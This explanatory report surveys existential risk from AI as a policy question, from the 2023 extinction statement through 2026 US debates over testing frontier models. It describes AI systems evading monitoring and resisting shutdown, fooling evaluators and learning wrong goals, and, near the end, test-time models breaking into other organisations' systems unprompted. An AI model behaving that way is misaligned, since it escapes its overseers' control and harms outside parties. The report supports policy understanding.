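# Existential risk from AI as a policy concern, and what policymakers know about frontier models

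## What existential risk from AI means and why officials must judge it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The definition includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose the power to shape what happens to them. Examples are a worldwide dictatorship that AI surveillance made impossible to overthrow, and a world in which AI systems ran the important institutions and nobody could correct them or switch them off.

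Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all worried that machines might escape human control, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recall in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. For decades few politicians had reason to care. That changed in 2023, when hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a short statement ranking the extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and governments began to hold summits on the subject. Ministers and legislators have since had to judge a danger that has never materialised. It would come from a technology that changes within months and that a few companies understand far better than officials do.

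### Existential, catastrophic and present

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as millions of deaths, that humanity would survive. For example, a small group might use an AI model to help design a pathogen, causing a pandemic that kills several million people before vaccines contain it. Survivors could still rebuild, investigate and pass laws to prevent another. An existential loss would allow no such correction, so societies cannot learn to regulate existential risks by studying the last disaster, as they usually do with dangerous technologies.

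Present harms are those AI already causes, including discrimination, fraud, disinformation and job loss. One example is the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Bengio and colleagues consider this well documented, but say systematic data on how often it happens are scarce. Officials therefore have incomplete evidence even about present harms, but they are debating the scale of harms known to exist.

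Official documents do not always distinguish these classes. Bengio and colleagues organise their review around "emerging risks", meaning any risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The term covers both AI-written scams and human extinction, so a reader who sees that a government "takes emerging risks seriously" cannot tell which of these the government means.

### Misuse and loss of control

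Officials mostly discuss two routes to catastrophe. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and governments worry most about biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that can explain laboratory procedures at an expert's level might lower the skill that an attacker needs. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The tests did not show that the models would help, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to tell how far the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds attackers back. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In one competition an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups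 already use AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same skill, so the net effect is unclear. Misuse is also hard to reverse once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), because nobody can recall them and users can remove the safeguards. Most misuse scenarios are catastrophic but not existential. They become existential if the damage is so great that civilisation never recovers, or if a small group uses AI to take power and keep it permanently.

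Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it, whether or not anyone intended harm. Bengio and colleagues reason that a system would need the capability to undermine control, for instance by evading monitoring and continuing to run despite attempts to shut it down. It would also need a propensity to use that capability in harmful ways, and people would have to have deployed it somewhere with enough access and permissions to do serious damage. Training can produce such a propensity, even though a machine has no obvious reason to resist its makers, because developers reward behaviour that scores well on a measure that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers right more often. In another, researchers trained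 an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither case is dangerous, but the concern is that the same kind of error could occur in a system that controls infrastructure and can defeat attempts to correct it.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems with little or no human involvement, makes this route more worrying in two ways. First, *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, warned that automated research might bring very capable systems sooner than expected and leave less time to prepare for them. Second, it could remove people from the work in which they now catch mistakes. If researchers no longer design each new model, a flaw they miss in one generation may shape the next, and they may understand each generation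 less well than the one before. Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, described the arrival of such systems as a "dangerous tipping point" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). It remains uncertain whether that point will come, and whether progress would then speed up sharply or be limited by shortages of chips, data and energy.

### Frontier models and abilities nobody has tested for

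A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write prose, produce computer code and answer chemistry questions, unlike a narrow system such as AlphaGo, which only plays Go. Because the definition is relative, the models it covers change with each major release. When the UK government wrote about frontier AI in 2023, it had models like GPT-4 in mind, but findings about GPT-4 no longer describe the frontier.

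Few organisations can build such a model. In 2023 the UK government estimated the total cost of developing one in the tens of millions of pounds. By early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put it at hundreds of millions of US dollars, for computing power, data and specialised staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known developers, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also build general-purpose models.

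These companies do not know exactly what their products can do, because of how they make them. An ordinary programmer writes instructions and can predict from them how the software will behave, but the developers of a frontier model specify only a learning process. The first phase, pre-training, runs the model on millions or billions of documents and adjusts its hundreds of billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. In the second phase, fine-tuning, developers train the model further on smaller, carefully chosen data to steer its behaviour. Nobody explicitly programs the model to find flaws in software or plan a chemical synthesis, and nobody can reliably identify such an ability by inspecting the finished numbers, which do not map neatly onto human concepts.

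Developers can forecast rather well how accurately a model will predict the next word, using "scaling laws" that link this accuracy to the amount of computing power and data. Average performance across many tasks also rises fairly predictably. But these forecasts do not extend to particular skills, so someone has to test the model to find out whether it has them. The UK government noted that developers had often failed to anticipate an ability before training, and that users sometimes discovered it only after release.

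The result of a capability test depends on how the testers set it up. Asking a model to work through a problem step by step can markedly improve its mathematics. Giving it a web browser, or software that lets it plan and carry out a series of actions, can add abilities it lacked when it could only reply with text. Standard tests also cap the computing power an AI agent can use, and the AI Security Institute, the UK's testing body, found that raising the cap changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. For this reason, "capability" here means what a model can do when it is well prompted and equipped, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. A failed attempt shows that these testers, with these tools, did not get the model to do the task. It is weaker evidence about what a more patient or better-funded attacker would achieve, and capability tests can fail in other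 ways too.

Governments have set up their own bodies to do such testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Cabinet Office. It tests leading models before and after their release so that ministers don't have to rely on the companies alone. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is industry's main federal contact for testing. Its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses its newer name. The center is much weaker than its role suggests. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an ABC News report from November 2026, described a tiny division that had no permanent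 leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### Three questions that debate runs together

Companies make part of this judgement each time they decide to release a model. Leaving all of it to them raises the same problem that economists see in pollution, because a developer that releases a dangerous model bears only a fraction of the harm and so has too little reason to prevent it. A firm that slows down alone may also lose ground to its rivals, and developers have commercial reasons to keep what they know private. Some of the decisions belong to governments in any case, such as whether the law should limit AI systems' access to power grids or financial systems.

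Officials who take up existential risk from AI soon face three questions, often in a single speech: how likely the harm is, what today's models can do, and what a government should do while it is uncertain. Each question requires a different kind of evidence, and answering one does not settle the others.

Nobody can calculate the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from AI using past cases, because there are none. Some experts consider human extinction through loss of control plausible. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Experts who put a number on the risk are therefore judging all of these matters at once.

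Research on the subject is easy to misread. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews studies of the capabilities that loss of control would require. It scores the studies on whether they measured what they set out to measure, covered the relevant ground and would hold outside the laboratory, and combines the scores into a verdict of "weak plausibility". The verdict reflects how immature the testing is. A minister might take it to mean that the danger is small, but the paper did not find this and explicitly rejects that reading.

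Researchers can test what today's models can do by experiment, which makes this the most tractable of the questions, but its answers also go out of date fastest. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of the time could not bring about loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. They also reported that the length of task an agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace the length more than triples in a year, so an official who quotes their conclusion in December 2026 will be describing older models.

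Deciding what to do involves costs and values as well as facts, and Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early on weak evidence may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. People who agree about the risk can still disagree about policy. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely might support compulsory reporting of AI incidents because it costs little and also helps against fraud and cyberattacks. A person who thinks it likely might oppose a national licensing scheme because they expect development to move abroad.

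Much confusion comes from jumping straight from a claim about AI's capabilities or risks to a policy. People who reject rules because current models lack a dangerous capability ignore how long preparation might take. Similarly, the possibility of extinction is not enough to justify stopping development without considering how probable it is, whether a halt would hold, and what people would forgo in medicine and science.

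As of December 2026, officials have less time to answer these questions than the 2023 debate assumed. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote in a letter of 29 November that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models". It also wrote that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them, though it said this was highly uncertain. Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. He also told the committee that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

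## What leaders and ministers said from 2023 to 2025

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US research and advocacy non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 professors of AI. Among the signatories were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building frontier models. A few politicians also signed, including Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

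David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a one-sentence statement because more people could agree to it than to a long letter. An open letter earlier that year had called for a pause in AI experiments, so people who opposed a pause could not sign it. The Statement contains no such demand and gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. A leader could quote it without committing to anything, and two leaders quoted it within five months.

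Some commentators suspected the company heads of wanting publicity, or rules that would burden smaller rivals. The first official reactions were guarded. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, shared the Statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, answered a question about it in general terms, saying that the country must mitigate AI's risks before it can seize its opportunities.

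### From the Statement to the Bletchley Declaration

Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023. She presented it as a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and offered no other evidence about extinction. She added that AI was moving faster than its own developers had expected, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

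Her proposals were broader than the warning. She urged the Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act quickly, but the Commission had proposed that law in April 2021, two years before the Statement. She also promised AI start-ups access to Europe's supercomputers, which could speed up AI development. The proposal closest to the warning was for a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts to study AI's risks and benefits. It was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments.

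Six weeks later Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the same sentence at the Royal Society in London. He had first listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with loss of control last, among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then told the public that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be extremely serious if it did happen and because many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of it.

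Sunak then announced that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He wanted to build that understanding first, through a taskforce with £100 million and a new AI Safety Institute, because only the developers were then testing their models and he did not want them "marking their own homework". Von der Leyen and Sunak drew nearly opposite conclusions about legislation from the same 22-word Statement, which ranks a problem but leaves open what to do about it.

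They did agree on a scientific panel, which Sunak also compared to the IPCC. After the summit, the government told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. That report grew out of the panel idea and began the review that Bengio and colleagues now publish.

On the day of his speech, Sunak released the government's analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and called it "a stark warning". The discussion paper *Frontier AI*, part of that release, is more cautious than that phrase suggests. The government said it was not a statement of policy. Its reviewers, who were not asked to endorse it, included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The paper groups the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and calls catastrophic loss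 of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The paper describes two ways people might lose control of AI. First, they might hand over more and more decisions because AI systems are cheaper or work better, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. As evidence, the paper notes that organisations keep extending the role of algorithms despite known failures, such as medical software that misdiagnosed patients. Second, AI systems might act to gain influence and reduce human control. As evidence for this, the paper cites only laboratory cases of unintended goals and early signs of skills such as persuasion and deception, which it judged insufficient to pose a significant risk at the time. It recommends more research "regardless of likelihood". It also says the "overarching" risk is that people might lose trust in AI and so miss its benefits. A minister could cite the paper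 as a reason to take loss of control seriously, but it offers little support for treating extinction as a priority equal to nuclear war.

At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". In its strongest passage, the governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration describes loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

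Drafting by consensus probably explains some of this. The text needed the agreement of 28 governments, so it could not go much further than the least worried of them would accept, and the hosts' own paper had just described the risk as disputed. The text covers AI's benefits first, then fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, which the governments called "critically important", and only then frontier AI. The commitments were also light. Governments would build shared evidence, adopt policies that could differ from country to country, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They also recommended that countries consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Still, Sunak got the international statement he had wanted on the nature of these risks, and in it the US and China both accepted that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe by accident.

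### Harris and the meaning of "existential"

On the day the summit opened, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech at the American embassy in London, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons, which she said people call existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence. She agreed that they "demand global action", then turned to people whom AI was already harming. When a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation.

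Harris used "existential" in two senses. Losing medical cover may kill a man, but it does not change humanity's prospects. Even her opening examples fit the usual definition only loosely. She described biological weapons that could endanger "the lives of millions", which would be a catastrophic risk but not necessarily an existential one, and she did not mention loss of control.

She wanted a definition of AI safety that covered "the full spectrum of AI risk", so that people with current grievances would not have to wait behind those worried about the future. That argument does not depend on the double meaning. Someone who accepts it might still want separate terms for the two kinds of harm, because a term that covers both does not help an official divide a budget between them.

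Harris announced a correspondingly wide range of measures, including a US AI Safety Institute, a reporting programme for unsafe AI in hospitals, tools to help people recognise AI-made audio and images, and a requirement in that week's executive order that developers give the government their safety test results. Ten foundations had pledged $200 million for work such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Harris also asked Congress for legislation, arguing that without strong oversight some technology companies put profit before their customers' wellbeing. She considered the voluntary promises AI companies had made that year only a first step. As evidence of harm, she described types of victim but named no case and gave no figure for how many there were.

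### US senators of both parties

In Congress, the most sustained public discussion took place in a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican. It began on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Statement, with Altman among the witnesses. According to his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), Hawley asked whether the country would balance innovation against its "ethical and moral responsibility to humanity, to liberty". He spoke in broad terms, but his office's headline focused on election integrity and company liability.

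The subcommittee came closer to the topic of existential risk on 25 July, when it heard Bengio, Amodei and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. In remarks published by his office, Senator Blumenthal said that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy" and was already "here and now". The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted such a discussion, commended senators and witnesses in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) for their "substantive discussion of existential risks from AI". It acknowledged that they also talked about privacy, misinformation and jobs.

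The official record of the same hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), shows that Hawley submitted a newspaper article on the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT took on human workers. So both parties were willing to hear about extinction and did not treat it as separate from more ordinary complaints about technology companies.

The senators relied heavily on witnesses who knew the companies from the inside. In September 2024 the same subcommittee invited former OpenAI and Google staff to a hearing on "insiders' perspectives". Hendrix (2024) published a transcript of the hearing.

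### The turn of 2025

The summits' focus had begun to shift before the new US administration took office. The Bletchley meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit", but its successor in May 2024 was the "AI Seoul Summit". There, ten countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration on AI's "opportunities and risks" (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). France called the next one, in February 2025, the "AI Action Summit". India, which co-hosted it, called its own meeting in February 2026 the "AI Impact Summit".

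The programme changed along with the title. The main themes in Paris were innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access for all, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). The French organisers hoped to attract money to Europe's AI industry. President Emmanuel Macron advertised the country's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Existential risk was therefore already a minor part of the agenda when the new American vice-president arrived.

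In *Remarks*, JD Vance (2025) said on 11 February that his subject was opportunity and that safety had been the subject of an earlier summit. He argued that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and would depend on power plants and chip factories. He also argued that the companies asking most insistently for safety rules are often those that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whom the rules would benefit.

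As evidence, Vance cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, over half of it in the United States. He also cited the legal costs that European privacy law imposes on small firms, and he mocked image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man. These points concern what regulation costs or how companies misuse their influence. He did not mention extinction, even to argue that it was unlikely. Near the end he compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse but not loss of control, because a sword does nothing unless somebody is holding it.

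He conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but said that "focus matters". More than 60 nations then signed a joint statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" and saw Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute as a sign that other countries were moving the same way.

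David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that events had refuted fears of an AI disaster. "Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote on X in August 2025, using a dismissive name for people who expect AI to end in disaster (quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). Fortune (2025) explained that he was referring to the forecast that one leading model would set off a rapid "takeoff" to artificial general intelligence. Sacks answered that five large American companies were competing at the frontier and that no single firm had ended up with all the power. He expected open models, which anyone can download, to provide 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He added that existing models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their output.

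This was the most specific case that a senior official made against existential risk in these years. In August 2025, competition among five companies was fair evidence against the forecast of a single runaway winner. It is weak evidence against the risk of misuse, which open models make harder to prevent, and competition also gives developers a reason to skimp on safety. The remark about objectives is relevant to loss of control, but the agent in the coin experiment learned the wrong objective without setting its own either. Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

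His later comments were more about his opponents than about AI. In November 2025 he attributed public dislike of AI to a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

Other officials took a similar tone. *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a Platformer column on the administration's record, quotes Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, complaining that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". It also quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who removed "safety" from the US institute's name in June 2025 and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators.

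Congress did not entirely follow. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects remarks that US politicians of both parties made in the summer of 2025. The book calls for governments to act on the danger, so the selection shows only that some politicians held such views. One of them called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Another refused to vote for a proposal to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years, describing it as "skynet and the rise of the machines". A third thought that Congress must not ignore the possible end of humanity while thoughtful people such as Hinton worried about it, which was the same reasoning, based on the same evidence, as Sunak's in 2023.

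### Four ways of framing the risk

These statements fall into four framings. The phrases below are typical of each, though most speakers used more than one.

| Framing | Typical phrase | What it implied for policy | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction as a global priority | "a global priority" (the Statement, quoted by von der Leyen and Sunak) | International scientific advice and cooperation; no agreement on legislation | The judgement of the experts and developers who signed |
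| One risk among many | "the full spectrum of AI risk" (Harris) | Wide programmes covering discrimination, fraud and weapons together | Typical victims of existing harms, without figures |
| A national security matter | "risks to national security" (Sunak) | Government testing of models; keeping AI technology from adversaries | Intelligence assessments; theft and surveillance by authoritarian states |
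| An obstacle to winning a race | "hand-wringing about safety" (Vance) | Fewer rules, more power plants and chip factories | Investment forecasts, compliance costs and competition between companies |

The extinction framing is easy to attack because it relies almost entirely on who is speaking. Sunak took the developers' warnings as a reason to act, since companies rarely volunteer that their product could be disastrous. Vance and Sacks were suspicious of the same companies' appeals, since large firms can afford rules that would put a small competitor out of business. Both inferences are reasonable up to a point. Commercial interest might explain why Altman signed the Statement, but it doesn't easily explain why more than 100 professors did. A company can also have a selfish reason for saying something true, so its motives can't settle how likely the danger is.

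The national security framing lasted longest because leaders who agreed on little else could use it. Sunak argued that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security", which justified a public body with access to the companies' models. Vance promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities", which accepted that some capabilities are dangerous but placed the danger abroad. Lutnick was more wary, and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. The framing works well for misuse, where there is an attacker to stop, but less well for loss of control, where a domestic company's own product might cause harm that nobody intended. It also gives officials little reason to examine harms like Harris's example of an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

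Treating caution as an obstacle changes the question from how likely a disaster is to what would be lost by delay. That question is legitimate, but the answer depends on whether falling behind a rival is worse than being first to build something uncontrollable. One politician quoted on the book's website used Vance's own terms to object that the race to be first in AI might turn out to be "the race to be the first to lose control".

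None of the leaders quoted here, on any side, cited a test result for a named model. Sacks came closest, with a general claim about what models could not yet do. The others argued from expert opinion, imagined or typical victims, or the economics of the industry, and could keep their positions whatever the next model was able to do.

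## How official positions changed in 2026

In March 2026 the US administration still held the position Vance had taken in Paris. On 20 March it published a framework for AI legislation that would have left American companies largely free to outpace their Chinese rivals, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, published a month later. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws without human guidance. By early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

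### Mythos and the comparison with drug approval

Mythos gave officials a specific model with a demonstrated, dangerous capability, which the debates of 2023 to 2025 had lacked. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that it found flaws in some of the most trusted software, including the Linux kernel, which runs many of the world's servers. Anthropic did not release the model to the public and gave only a few dozen companies access.

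Vance was among the first to react. A week before Anthropic released Mythos, he and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, questioned the heads of leading technology companies about the security of AI models, according to *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Reuters, 2026), which cites CNBC. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes Vance's call with chief executives in April, after a White House briefing on the latest models. He told them that such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants because local governments could not handle the attacks. "We all need to work together on this," he said, according to people familiar with the call.

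The change in Vance's position was narrower than his mockery of "hand-wringing about safety" fourteen months earlier suggests. He was worried about misuse, which his earlier comparison of AI to a sword had allowed for. He does not mention extinction or loss of control in any report of the call.

Bessent called the heads of several large American banks to Washington for a closed meeting about AI and cyberattacks. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, went furthest in public. On 6 May he said the White House was studying an order under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported.

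The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new medicine off the American market until the maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Applying this rule to AI would reverse the burden of proof. Developers now decide for themselves when a model is ready, but under Hassett's scheme they would have had to satisfy the government first. The scheme would also have been hard to carry out, because drug trials test a medicine for a stated use and a frontier model has no single use.

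Some commentators overestimated how much the administration's position had changed, as soon became clear. Axios wrote of a "sea change" in Washington. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described "a mild panic" and noted that the White House was reviving the kind of review that Trump had abolished on the first day of his second term.

### Resistance inside the White House

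Hassett backed away from his comparison after about a week. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

Sacks had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in late March but kept much of his influence. He accepted that Mythos was a serious matter for cybersecurity, but complained on his podcast that people were treating it "like some existential threat". He said it wasn't one "as long as everyone does what they're supposed to do", by which he meant using AI to strengthen their defences. He was right on the usual definition, because humanity would survive even a devastating wave of cyberattacks. But his condition is hard to meet, because "everyone" has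 to include the small-town water plants that worried Vance.

Sacks also argued that what American laboratories did was not "the real issue", because he expected Chinese models, among others, to have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months. He thought the country should harden its systems at once. A licence for American models would not bind a Chinese developer. But if dangerous capabilities are six months away everywhere, the government has more reason to see the American versions early, and the draft order would have helped it do so.

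Under the draft order, companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for it. Trump had invited executives to watch him sign it on 21 May, and some were already on their way when he postponed the signing indefinitely. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all telephoned Trump to object, according to press accounts collected in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the scheme, but he reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice and that a later administration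 could easily make it compulsory.

In Paris, Vance had warned that dominant companies ask for safety rules to hold back their rivals. In May, large companies were on both sides of the debate over testing. Musk and Zuckerberg were also building advanced models, and had as much commercial reason to oppose testing as Anthropic and OpenAI might have had to support it.

Journalists with sources in the administration describe a quarrel about how fast to act and who should be in charge, as well as about principle. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Commerce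 Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the testing. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism* summarises a Politico report that divided the West Wing into three camps. Sacks and his allies wanted the government to stay out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted higher barriers around models like Mythos in case China got hold of them. Bessent and Wiles wanted little regulation but an early, voluntary look at new models. As reported, none of these positions depended on a view about loss of control.

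In June Trump signed a narrower order that did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that this showed "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, were still in charge.

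Lutnick's actions in the same month also qualify that verdict. In 2025 he had promised that innovators would "no longer be limited" by his department's standards, but the department now ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours and restored access gradually after negotiations, according to Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Axios judged that these controls had in effect created a licensing regime. About three weeks earlier, Sacks had helped to stop a voluntary scheme because it might turn into a licence, yet the controls the administration imposed were closer to a licence than that scheme was.

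The administration still refused to adopt licensing. Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, said in July that the administration would not require formal licences, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Officials who saw great danger in the models did not necessarily want to slow them down. On 30 June John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said it would not be misplaced to call their capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". In the same speech he argued that his agency could not wait for a risk-free approach and had to adopt the technology aggressively, as The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach* reported.

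By September the main rivalry was between the Commerce Department and the White House science office under Kratsios, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). A White House spokesperson called this "fake news". Officials were still debating whether to create an industry-style regulator for AI, while publicly urging other G20 countries not to create their own. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, opposed a new body because he thought "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

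### Incidents in testing and warnings from staff

In July OpenAI disclosed that during a security test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, without being instructed to. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). Meta reported a similar case.

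These events matter to the debate because they happened outside the laboratory. Before then, officials who worried about loss of control could point mostly to experiments like the one with the misplaced coin. People did regain control, so the incidents were not loss of control in the full sense. They are better evidence of models' tendency to overstep their instructions than of any ability to resist correction. Anthropic found its cases only when it reviewed old tests, which is also troubling.

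Democrats in Congress responded first. On 3 August five senators, among them Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration that the government "cannot be passive" as such capabilities emerge. But they mainly complained that its restrictions on AI models were unpredictable and might drive customers to Chinese alternatives. A week later 29 members of the House asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents during tests, and 22 asked Anthropic about its safety protocols. According to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026), they cited a report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier OpenAI tests. The administration said very little in public about the incidents. On 7 August Trump complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

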